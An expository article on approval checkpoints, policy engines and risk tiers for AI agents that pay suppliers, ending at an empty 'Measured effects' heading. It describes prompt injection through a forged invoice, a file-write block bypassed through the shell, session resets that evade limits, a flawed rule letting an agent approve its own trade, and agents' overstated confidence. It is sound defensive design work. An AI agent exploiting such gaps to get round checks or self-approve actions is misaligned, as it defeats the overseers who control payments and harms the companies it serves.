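# Approval checkpoints and emergency revocation for high-impact AI agent actions

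## How agents act, and where an action can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. A tool is any outside system the model can operate through software, such as a search engine, a command line or a company's payment interface. An agent's mistake can lose money or empty a database before any person has looked, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence that somebody still has to act on.

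Organisations that give agents consequential work can add checkpoints, which are points in the execution path where software holds an action until it receives a verdict on whether to proceed. The verdict can come from a policy engine, which is software that evaluates written rules and returns the same verdict for the same inputs. It can also come from a human approver, who has authority over the matter and reads the proposed action before accepting or refusing it, or from an AI verifier, a model run separately from the acting agent to judge the proposed action. These three make different kinds of mistakes.

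### One payment, from invoice to bank

A manufacturing company might let an agent pay its suppliers, with tools to read incoming invoices, edit the bank details in the supplier file, and release payments. An invoice for €48,000 arrives from a regular supplier, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent reads the invoice, enters the new account number and releases the money. If a criminal wrote the note, the company has paid the criminal and still owes the supplier.

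This fraud can be committed without AI. *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes an Australian construction firm that paid AU$900,000 on a fraudulent invoice in 2024. Criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details, so the invoice came from the supplier's genuine email address. The firm's bank later recovered most of the money.

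To release the €48,000, the model first outputs a tool call, which is text that names a tool and its parameters (supplier, account, amount) in a format that a protocol fixes in advance. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes such protocols as machine-readable contracts for calling tools and managing permissions, and calls the software environment around the model the harness. The harness runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. No money moves until the harness carries out this call, so an operator can still stop the payment by halting the harness or the computers it runs on, though this also stops everything else the agent was doing.

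The call then reaches an enforcement point, the component outside the agent that lets a tool call through or stops it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the procedure formally. Let *s* be the state of the relevant records before the call *t*, and let Δ be the function that gives the state after it. The monitor suspends the call, computes *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*) without touching the real records, and applies the policy to *s′*. If the verdict is "block", the state stays at *s* and the agent receives feedback so that it can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the new state. For the supplier's invoice, *s′* is a ledger with €48,000 less in it and one more invoice marked as paid. A policy can catch a double payment or an overdrawn account this way, but not the false account number, because neither *s* nor *s′* records who owns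 the account.

Whether an effect is authorised often depends on where a piece of information came from and what the user intended, which takes time to check. A monitor that must release or refuse an effect immediately will err towards refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor that can also hold an effect. A change to the company's own records can go into a staging area while the agent carries on, but a payment to an outsider can only be held.

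A call that gets through still needs a credential, the key or token by which the payment system recognises an authorised caller. If the key is stored in the agent's environment, any code the agent runs can bypass the enforcement point and call the payment system directly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several designs that leave the key with an intermediary instead. In one of them, SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a custodian holds the credentials, validates the approval and executes the matching operation itself. Withdrawing the key is also a convenient way to cut an agent off, because further payments then fail regardless of what the model writes.

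An agent with too many permissions is dangerous even if its own model behaves well. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario very close to that of the paying agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and approves payments without setting off an alert. The agencies want credentials for high-impact actions to be issued only when needed ("just-in-time"), so that the agent has no standing credentials to steal, and they want a fresh policy decision for every request. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk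 and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out giving an agent control over suppliers' bank details.

Many companies send payments in batches, so the €48,000 may sit in a queue for some hours before the bank receives it, and a person can still cancel it during that time. But an approval can go stale while the action waits, as Zhou and Zhang point out. Suppose the finance department approves the payment at noon and the agent edits the supplier's bank details at one o'clock. The approval then covers a transfer to an account that the approver never saw. Either the payment system has to check again just before sending, or the approval has to name the exact account and amount. Retries also need care, since an agent that never received confirmation of a payment may send it twice.

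After that, the bank has the order. *Kairos* counts an effect on an outside party as irreversible from the moment of sending. The Australian case shows that this is a little too strict for bank transfers. But the recovery there depended on the bank stepping in, and a company cannot rely on that when designing its controls.

It may be better to hold the agent's edit to the supplier file for approval than its release of the payment. By the time the agent releases the money, the false account number is already in the file, so comparing the payment with the file won't reveal the fraud. An expert in the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* gives similar advice about ordinary fraud, recommending that companies confirm a vendor is real before entering it in the system.

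### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a checkpoint

The simplest safeguard is an instruction in the agent's prompt (the text the company gives the model before work starts), such as "Never change a supplier's bank details without approval from finance." A capable model may well comply nearly every time, but the instruction is still not a checkpoint, for reasons that computer security researchers worked out half a century ago.

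Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when some of them might be malicious. The report builds on the idea of a reference monitor, which validates every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

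- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter it, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these three requirements to a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, and it met none of them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and testers had already broken into it several times.

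*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to current defences for agents and finds that rules in the prompt meet none of the requirements. The sentence about bank details is not always invoked, because it is only part of the model's input and the model may not follow it. It is not tamper-proof, because the invoice enters the same input, and a criminal can add a line to the invoice claiming that finance has already approved the change. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an agent will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. Nobody can verify the rule either, since its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour people cannot inspect. Training a model to rank its operator's instructions above other text partly meets the requirement of being always invoked and fails the other two. Companies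 still have good reason to write such rules, because every bad call the model does not propose is one fewer for the checkpoint to catch.

Some recent designs give the model no authority at all. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes one called Intent-Governed Access Control. Software converts a trusted request into a short-lived certificate, limits the available tools accordingly, and checks each proposed call and its effects before execution. Even if someone deceives the model into proposing a payment, the payment cannot go through unless the certificate covers it.

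The check must be outside the model, but Li and colleagues also found that this is not enough. In their experiments with coding agents, a file tool refused to write outside the permitted folder, but the same write then succeeded through the command line. The paying agent would have the same gap in its checks if, for example, its reporting tool could write to the supplier database. Closing every such path is hard even for someone who sets out to do it. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a gateway for tool calls into an operating system's kernel, at first claimed complete coverage of 123 paths. A later count on the running system found 59 paths from agent to system, of which 43 had a check, and the revised paper withdraws the claim.

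Human approvers and AI verifiers appear to fail the size requirement, since nobody can test a person or a large model completely. A designer can reduce this problem by separating the judging of an action from the stopping of it. The enforcement point can then be a program small enough for engineers to verify, which holds a call, confirms that a valid verdict has arrived for exactly that call, and acts on it. The verdict may still be wrong, and an AI verifier has the added weakness that some of the text it reads comes from the agent it is judging.

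### Two keys

Older institutions often require two verifiers, because any one can be wrong or corrupt. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this principle "separation of privilege" and lists it among eight design principles for secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection. The paper's examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

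The two-person rule is the military form of an approval checkpoint. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* says the rule is meant to stop a subverted individual from acting alone, and gives the example of a Titan missile crew that kept the launch codes behind two separate padlocks. The rule guards against one disloyal or unstable officer, but it fails if a forged order convinces both officers.

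Finance has a milder version called maker-checker, in which one employee, the maker, enters a payment and another, the checker, reviews and releases it. This guards against typing errors and employees paying themselves. It does much less against an outsider who deceives both employees, so "no single deception" is too strong a description here. A second clerk checking the Australian firm's invoice would have seen the same genuine email address. The checker helps against this kind of fraud only by consulting different evidence, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

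Sunrate's *AI-driven Business Payments Risk Management* (2026), a blog post by a payments company, observes that firms designed dual authorisation and supplier verification to stop people from deceiving other people. Although the company has a commercial interest, its point applies to an agent that both edits the supplier file and releases the money, because it then acts as maker and checker. Splitting the job between two agents formally restores the control, but adds little protection if both run on the same model and read the same invoice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend agreement between several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and human approval as well for high-stakes ones.

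### Before, during and after the action

A checkpoint applies before an agent acts. The same agencies ask for mandatory approval at these decision steps, but also for live monitoring with the ability to interrupt the agent while it runs, and for auditing and reversal once the task is over.

Monitoring during a run can catch what a check on a single call misses. A change of bank details and a payment of €48,000 are each ordinary, but when the payment is the largest of the month and follows the change within an hour, it is worth a phone call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses this to argue for observing every step, including the harmless ones, because software judges each step against the record of earlier ones. It also separates mediation (observing and evaluating an action) from enforcement (blocking, changing or undoing it).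 A dashboard that shows the payment leaving provides only mediation. If monitoring runs alongside the agent without holding its calls, the first bad payment may go out before the alarm, so the monitoring mainly protects against later ones.

Review afterwards takes the least effort of the three, and Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of it called compromise recording. They gave the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, which a thief can only open by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know about the theft. Knowing about a loss is useful when the owner can repair it, as when a general replaces a battle plan that the enemy has read. They added that computer systems rarely relied on compromise recording, because a clever intruder can erase the traces. In the procurement scenario, the attacker doesn't need to erase anything, because every fraudulent approval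 appears in the log under a trusted agent's name. Review afterwards suits mistakes such as a miscoded ledger entry, which a bookkeeper can easily reverse at the end of the month. It is less useful once money has reached a stranger's account, because by then it mostly establishes how much the company has lost.

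## Which actions count as high-impact

A company cannot have a person check every tool call, so it has to choose which ones to hold for approval. The obvious candidates are high-impact actions, meaning tool calls, or series of them, whose harm would be large, hard to reverse or borne by people outside the task. Whether an action is high-impact depends on the size of the possible loss, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people or systems the action affects, whether it reaches outsiders, and whether it changes what the agent may do.

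None of these works as a test by itself. A transfer of €48,000 between two of the company's own accounts is as large as the payment to the criminal, but the company can move the money back the same afternoon. Nobody can recall a sent email, whether it tells a supplier that payment is on its way or attaches the bank details of every supplier. Fixing the postcode format in 3,000 supplier records does less harm than deleting the only copy of one contract. Sending an outsider a note that their invoice has arrived is harmless, while wiping the company's own ledger could stop the business for a week.

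Outsiders' losses still need separate attention because they don't appear in the company's books. If the agent pays a two-person workshop a month late, the company gains a little interest, but the workshop may be unable to pay wages.

The fifth property covers actions that the other four miss. Suppose the agent raises its own payment limit from €1,000 to €100,000. No money moves, only one setting changes, an administrator can change it back, and no outsider is affected. But the €1,000 limit no longer restricts the agent's later payments. Some permission changes hardly matter, such as gaining read access to a calendar of bank holidays. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) sets a strict rule for a related case, "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. Any attempt by the agent to edit a loaded skill needs approval and an entry in the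 audit log.

Metere also defines an effect as reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without help from anyone else. Under this definition, sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting a file from a remote store that the software doesn't control. The same edit can be reversible or irreversible depending on whether it passes through a buffer that can undo it, so a company can make some actions reversible by building such a buffer.

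### How common such actions are

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

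Agents make many calls, so even a rate of 0.8% per call can affect many runs. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, about 55% of runs of 100 calls would contain at least one. The actual spread is surely uneven, since an agent that writes to customers will take far more irreversible actions than one that edits code, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

Claude also scored the calls for risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Most groups scored low. The highest published average, 6.0, was for planting code that steals access keys. However, Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests, and it could not tell whether the financial trades in its data were real.

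Tools that let agents do riskier work are spreading. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of published servers (small programs that offer tools to agents) able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These figures reflect what developers are trying out more than what agents do in production, because they count downloads and published servers rather than actions taken.

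### Tiers and escalation rules

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions into three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent simply takes them. Notify actions are medium-risk and go ahead while an operator is notified. Approve actions are "high-risk or irreversible" and wait for a person's explicit consent. The gateway enforces the tiers as written rules.

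Because the last tier uses "or", even a small action needs a person's approval if it is irreversible. A €12 payment for printer paper is irreversible under Metere's definition, so it would wait for approval just as the €48,000 payment does.

Companies also need a default for actions that nobody thought to classify. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks actions on a deny list, then allows those on an allow list, and sends the rest to a human. A new kind of action therefore goes to a human until someone adds it to a list. Broad categories delay safe actions, while very narrow ones are hard to maintain.

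*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a shorter rule for escalation, which means passing a held action to a verifier with more authority or information. An agent escalates if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. The rule is easy to apply, but each condition can work poorly in ordinary cases.

### Cases that simple rules get wrong

Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $100 without approval, and the agent issues 40 refunds of $90. Every refund passes, and the shop pays out $3,600. A criminal may have discovered the limit, or the agent may have misread a complaint and repeated itself. The shop needs a second limit on the running total. With a daily limit of $500 per recipient, the gateway would hold the sixth refund to the same recipient, because it would bring the total to $540. The shop also needs a limit across all recipients,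 because a criminal can open several accounts. That limit has to be looser, since a faulty batch of kettles can lead to 40 legitimate refunds in a day. Anthropic's count would have missed this pattern of small refunds, because each call was judged in isolation.

The change of bank details is harder to identify as high-impact because no total shows its effect. The edit costs nothing and the company can reverse it, and the later payment looks routine, so a rule that scores each step by its immediate effect will pass both. The edit's impact has to include the payments it will redirect, which makes it a €48,000 action on the day the agent makes it, and more if the supplier invoices monthly.

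Reading data should count as a high-impact action when the data is secret and the agent has some way of passing it on. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a risk score for insurers that multiplies an action's irreversibility by a weighted sum of other factors, such as how far the damage could spread. Read-only actions get an irreversibility of zero, so their total score is zero regardless of the other factors. Irreversibility was the most informative factor in the paper's tests, and the formula is sensible for deleted files or bad database writes. But if an agent opens a file containing the key to the payment system, the key enters the text the model works from and may end up in a log or an email. The company can replace a leaked key, but it can't undo the disclosure of a salary list or a medical record. In Anthropic's data, retrieving patients'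 medical records had an average risk score of 4.4, among the highest published.

Irreversibility is a poor test for emails, because none can be undone and most are trivial. Holding every email for approval would make the few that matter easy to miss. The recipient and contents are better guides. A standard payment notice to the supplier's address on file can go out without approval, while a message with an attachment to a new address deserves review.

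### The agent's own confidence

Roitman's rule also depends on how sure the agent is. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) likewise suggests human authorisation for low-confidence actions, but it illustrates its framework with an email agent and does not test it. Evidence on the reliability of agents' stated confidence is discouraging.

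In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models, then had each model review its own solutions and estimate the probability that each was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but it solved 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 73% and solved 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 61% and solved 27%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact gaps may have changed.

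Rescaling the estimates to correct for uniform overconfidence only helps an operator if successes get higher estimates than failures, and here they barely did. The chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure was between 51% and 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports overconfidence, but finds its scores useful for ranking cases, provided nobody reads them as probabilities before recalibration.

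Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent in a simulated environment received rewards for stating confidence that matched the outcome of its task. Its calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks it would fail. Telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task remained harder. An agent trained this way to pay invoices might correctly predict that it does badly on handwritten ones but still miss the error when it misreads one.

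Leaving the whole decision to the model adds another unknown, which is how much risk it will accept. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. The researchers then trained another small model to weigh the downsides of each option explicitly. It chose correctly almost every time when they supplied the accuracy figure, but only about 84% of the time when they left it out, because it made up a figure.

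Confidence is also a weak safeguard against fraud, because a well-forged invoice can make the agent very confident. It therefore seems reasonable to let low confidence trigger a review, but not to let high confidence cancel one. Roitman's rule works this way, because any one of its conditions is enough to trigger a review.

### Weighing the loss against the cost of review

A company can derive a threshold instead of guessing one. Let *π* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *m* the reviewer's miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer lets through. Let *C* be the cost of the review, including the delay and the occasional good payment that the reviewer wrongly blocks. Without a review the expected loss is *πL*. With one, it is *πmL* plus the cost *C*. Review is the cheaper option when

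*π*(1 − *m*)*L* > *C*,

that is, when the expected loss prevented exceeds the cost of review and delay. Xu and colleagues reach the same condition in a more general form.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a review costs €20 and catches 80% of bad payments, and that one in 1,000 payments to long-standing accounts is wrong. Reviewing a €600 payment prevents €0.48 of expected loss, less than the review costs. The break-even point is €25,000, so the €48,000 payment should wait for approval even if the account hasn't changed. If one in 100 changes to bank details is fraudulent, reviewing the change before a €48,000 payment prevents €384 of expected loss, compared with €38.40 when the account is unchanged.

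DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that, with a perfect reviewer, the agent should act alone only if its probability of being right, *π*, is at least 1 − *C*/*L*. For a potential loss of €48,000 and a €20 review, that is 99.96%. No agent in the studies above could justify that much confidence in itself, so it is better to estimate *π* from the company's records of similar actions.

The formula changes if the reviewer takes over the task instead of just allowing or blocking the action. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses this arrangement with a reviewer who is right with probability *q*. At the last step, the agent should hand over if its own probability of being right is below *q* − *C*/*L*. With a 95% reliable reviewer and the same costs, an agent that is actually right 96% of the time should keep the decision. A reviewer who only allows or blocks the action can still be useful without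 being better than the agent, because the payment only goes wrong if both err.

### Rare and very large losses

The criterion works badly for disasters because it depends on a probability that the company can't measure. Suppose a maintenance command has one chance in two million of destroying the ledger and all its backups, at a cost of €20 million. The expected loss is €10, so a €20 review isn't worth it. But if the company knows only that the agent has run the command 10,000 times without trouble, it can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate the expected loss is €6,000, and the review is worth it.

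Even with the right probability, the formula treats one loss of €20 million as equal to a million losses of €20, although the company would survive the small ones. Xu and colleagues therefore add a measure of tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. When a loss is this rare and nothing is lost otherwise, that average is 20 times the expected loss, or €200, so the command now waits for approval. At one chance in 50 million, the average would be €8 and the command would go through. The measure changes which commands need approval, but the result still depends on *π*.

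In their test on 1,000 records of coding agents, controls triggered by estimated loss cut this tail measure by 72%. The controls also protected as well as a panel of AI models, while reviewing 18.8% of runs instead of 51.3%. The losses were estimated from public incidents because no insurer yet has a history of claims. The result is some evidence that selective review can work as well as reviewing much more, but weak evidence about the size of the losses.

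A fixed ceiling on *L* is safer than a calculation when the company could not survive the loss. An action whose *L* is above the ceiling needs approval however unlikely the harm seems, or the agent doesn't get permission to take it. The same goes for serious harm to outsiders, which a company's estimate of *L* tends to leave out.

### Sorting the paying agent's actions

The table applies AWS's three tiers to the supplier-payment agent, using the invented figures above.

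| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its purchase order | Autonomous | Changes nothing and uses only data that the task requires |
| Correct a ledger code | Autonomous | A bookkeeper can reverse it |
| Email a standard payment notice to the address on file | Notify | Irreversible, but the fixed wording leaves little to go wrong |
| Pay €600 to a long-standing account | Notify | Irreversible, but review costs more than it saves; counts towards a daily total |
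| Pay €48,000 to a long-standing account | Approve | Above the €25,000 break-even point |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Approve | Reversible in the file, but redirects every later payment |
| Export the whole supplier file | Approve | A read, but one that could expose many outsiders' data |
| Raise its own payment limit | Approve, or deny outright | Weakens the control on everything it does next |

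The two "notify" rows depart from AWS's wording, which would send both actions to a person because they are irreversible. The third and fourth rows also show why a company can't classify actions by tool alone, since the same email or payment tool can produce a trivial action or a serious one. One company also can't copy another's table. For example, a charity with €30,000 in the bank would need a payment threshold far below €25,000, even if its suppliers were just as honest.

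## Policy engines as verifiers

Sorting actions into tiers has no effect until software enforces those tiers on every tool call. A policy engine can do this for any rule that people can write down exactly. One example is Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, which reaches decisions by a procedure that can be described in a few lines.

### How Cedar reaches a verdict

A Cedar request has four parts. The principal is whoever would take the action, such as the paying agent, and the action is the operation itself, such as releasing a payment. The resource is what the action affects, here a supplier. The context is a record of other relevant facts, such as the amount.

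Cedar's documentation describes how the engine compares the request with each written policy. A policy starts with "permit" or "forbid", names the principals, actions and resources it covers, and can add conditions. The engine then combines the results:

1. If any forbid policy applies, it denies the request.
2. If no forbid policy applies but at least one permit policy does, it allows the request.
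3. If no policy applies, it denies the request.

Denial by default means that the agent can't use a tool until somebody writes a permit for it. Because no permit can override a forbid, a company can add a prohibition without checking it against its existing permits. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that the engine has both properties and that the order in which it evaluates policies doesn't affect its decisions.

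### A policy for the paying agent

The following policy covers two of the paying agent's tools. The €25,000 limit is the break-even point from the earlier calculation, and the other limits are invented.

```
@id("payments")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payer",
  action == Action::"ReleasePayment",
  resource
);

@id("review")
@ask("finance")
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"payer",
  action == Action::"ReleasePayment",
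  resource
)
when {
  context.amount > 25000 ||
  context.paidToday + context.amount > 40000 ||
  context.daysSinceBankChange < 30
}
unless { context.approved };

@id("own-limit")
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"payer",
  action == Action::"ChangePaymentLimit",
  resource
);
```

The first policy permits all payments. The "review" policy takes that permission back if the payment is large, if it would bring the day's total above €40,000, or if the supplier's bank details changed in the last 30 days (the symbol || means "or"). It stops applying once somebody has approved the payment. The last policy prevents the agent from changing its own limit. Three requests, none of them approved yet, give these results:

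| Request | Policies that apply | Cedar's verdict | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €600; €2,000 already paid today; bank details unchanged for 400 days | payments | Allow | Releases the payment |
| Raise own payment limit to €100,000 | own-limit | Deny | Refuses |
| Pay €48,000; bank details changed today | payments, review | Deny | Holds the payment and asks finance |

Cedar would deny the agent's request to raise its limit even without the last policy, because no other policy permits it. The explicit prohibition would still block the change if a colleague later wrote a permit that was too broad. Cedar would also deny an edit to a supplier's bank details, since no policy mentions the tool for making one. To move such edits into the approval tier, the company would add a permit and a second "review" policy for them.

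Missing information can cause a more dangerous result. If evaluating a policy produces an error, Cedar skips that policy. Its designers feared that an application with 100 working policies would otherwise stop when somebody added a faulty one. Suppose the agent tries to make the day's first payment, €20,000 to an account that changed yesterday, and the field *daysSinceBankChange* is missing. The first two conditions in "review" are false and the third produces an error. Cedar skips the whole policy, "payments" still applies, and the money goes out. Cedar reports the error along with its verdict, so the gateway can be programmed to refuse whenever an error appears, and for payments it should be.

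### Turning a refusal into a request for approval

Cedar can only allow or deny, so the gateway has to produce the third outcome in the table. The policy above carries a label for this purpose, *@ask("finance")*. Cedar calls such labels annotations, and they don't affect its verdict, according to the pkg.go.dev documentation for a Go version of Cedar. But Cedar's response names the policies that caused a denial, so the gateway can look up their labels, hold the payment and ask finance. If an unlabelled forbid also applied, the refusal is final. Once finance approves, the gateway resubmits the request with *approved* set to true. "Review" then no longer applies, and Cedar allows the payment.

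A gateway can get the same result from an engine that gives no reasons by querying it twice. It first submits the request with *approved* set to false. If the engine denies it, the gateway resubmits it with *approved* set to true, without releasing the action. If the engine allows the second request, only approval is missing. If it denies both, no approver can release the action, so the gateway doesn't need to ask one.

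*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an engine that returns both a decision and a list of obligations, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit record. Its output is Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ), where *q* is the request, Π the set of policies, *d* the decision and Γ the list of obligations. The authors work for a company in this business, and they credit the idea of obligations to XACML, a policy standard from 2005. Obligations have an advantage over labels because they make the need for approval part of the policy language, so it doesn't depend on a private convention between the policy's author and the gateway's programmer.

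### Running totals and recent changes

Two of the conditions in "review" depend on facts that aren't in the tool call. Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so something else has to supply the day's total and the age of the bank details. If the total is correct, the 67th €600 payment in one day goes to finance, because it would bring the total to €40,200. If *paidToday* stays at zero, the agent can keep making €600 payments all day.

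The agent must not supply these facts, because a criminal who can deceive it about an invoice can also get it to report that it has paid nothing today, or that finance has approved. The gateway should take the total from the payment system, the date of the last change from the supplier file's change log, and the approval from the system where finance records it. The agent can supply the amount and account number, provided the payment tool uses exactly the values that the engine checked, so that a false amount changes the payment itself and can't be used to disguise it.

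A running total can be out of date even if nobody has tampered with it. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from AWS in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero because all three are still under way, so $6,000 leaves the account. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and the engine then denies the third transfer because it would bring the total to $6,000.

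*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a research system in which software records whatever the agent's read-only tools return, then checks each call that would change something against this record. The checks are 28 hand-written conditions for airline, retail and telecom tasks. Because the agent doesn't write the record, this is an improvement on relying on the agent's own claims, but the record is only as recent as the last lookup. If a colleague corrects bank account details after the agent has looked them up, the check will compare the payment with the old details.

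### AgentCore Policy

AWS sells a policy engine for agents called AgentCore Policy. It enforces rules at a gateway between agents and their tools, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A company can write its rules in Cedar or describe them in ordinary English. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model drafts policies from the English descriptions, and software then checks that the policies refer to real tools and contain no impossible conditions. If the policies would always deny a tool, the gateway leaves it off the agent's list of tools.

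AgentCore uses Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in 2026, for rules that depend on earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that permits an agent to sell shares only if, within the previous hour, an approval tool returned "approved" for the same stock and number of shares. This is another way to require approval first with an engine that only allows or denies, because the sale fails until the approval is in the record.

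HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a tutorial by AWS engineers, includes a rule that requires approval for trades above $25,000 and is meant to limit each approval to one trade. But the rule checks for the word "approved" in the approval tool's input, which the caller writes, rather than in its output. If the agent can call that tool, and the tool doesn't check with a person, the agent can approve its own trade. The rule also doesn't tie the approval to a particular stock or amount. It doesn't treat an approval as used until a trade has completed, so a second trade sent while the first is in progress would seem to pass on the same approval.

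AgentCore evaluates these rules within a single session, which is a group of requests that share an identifier chosen by the calling application. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session, so such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. If the paying agent gets a new session for each invoice, its daily total never exceeds one invoice. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* suggests using one stable identifier per user for limits that should hold across conversations. It also explains that when requests pass through AWS's own software for running agents, the identifier is carried in a signed token that intermediaries can't alter.

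Two other restrictions affect the paying agent. When an administrator adds or changes one of these rules, AgentCore ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. An edit at noon therefore erases the morning's total. Rules can also look back at most 24 hours, so a criminal who gets the bank details changed on Monday only has to wait until Wednesday for the payment. A company could address the 24-hour limit by building a tool that checks the supplier file's change log, and permitting a payment only if the tool has just confirmed that the same account has been on file for at least 30 days.

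### What formal analysis can prove

A policy engine always gives the same verdict for the same inputs, so marking an invoice as urgent or as coming from the chief executive does not change the comparison of €48,000 with €25,000. The criminal can still influence what the agent requests, but persuasive wording cannot change the engine's verdict on that request.

Cedar also has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so its policies are simple enough for software to translate into mathematical formulas. The software can then check a policy against every possible request, while ordinary testing covers only the requests somebody thought to try. AWS gives examples of mistakes this analysis finds. One policy allows refunds only to customers whose tier is both gold and platinum, so it can never allow any. Another permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which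 covers every order. In a third, a permit for refunds below $100 has no effect because a forbid covers the same customers up to $500.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a set of policies. AWS describes an edit to a rule that blocked bulk discounts on limited editions. The new version blocks them only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The extra condition makes the policy more permissive, so a discount on 73 limited-edition items now goes through. A reviewer could easily miss this because the added condition looks stricter.

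The analysis can't establish whether a rule is the one the company wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* introduces the language with a requirement that refunds be $500 or less, but implements it as "less than 500", which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The policy is consistent, so a search for contradictions would not flag it. In a more serious case, the trading tutorial's rule for capping the total value of trades adds up a figure from requests for market prices instead of from the trades. Since professionals make such mistakes in published examples, companies should test their own policies on requests whose correct verdict they already know.

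According to InfoQ, rules about earlier calls can't be analyzed this way, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The paying agent's policy avoids the problem by taking the day's total as a number in the context. The software can then prove that the policy blocks any unapproved payment that would bring *paidToday* above €40,000, but it can't prove that *paidToday* is correct.

### Measured effects

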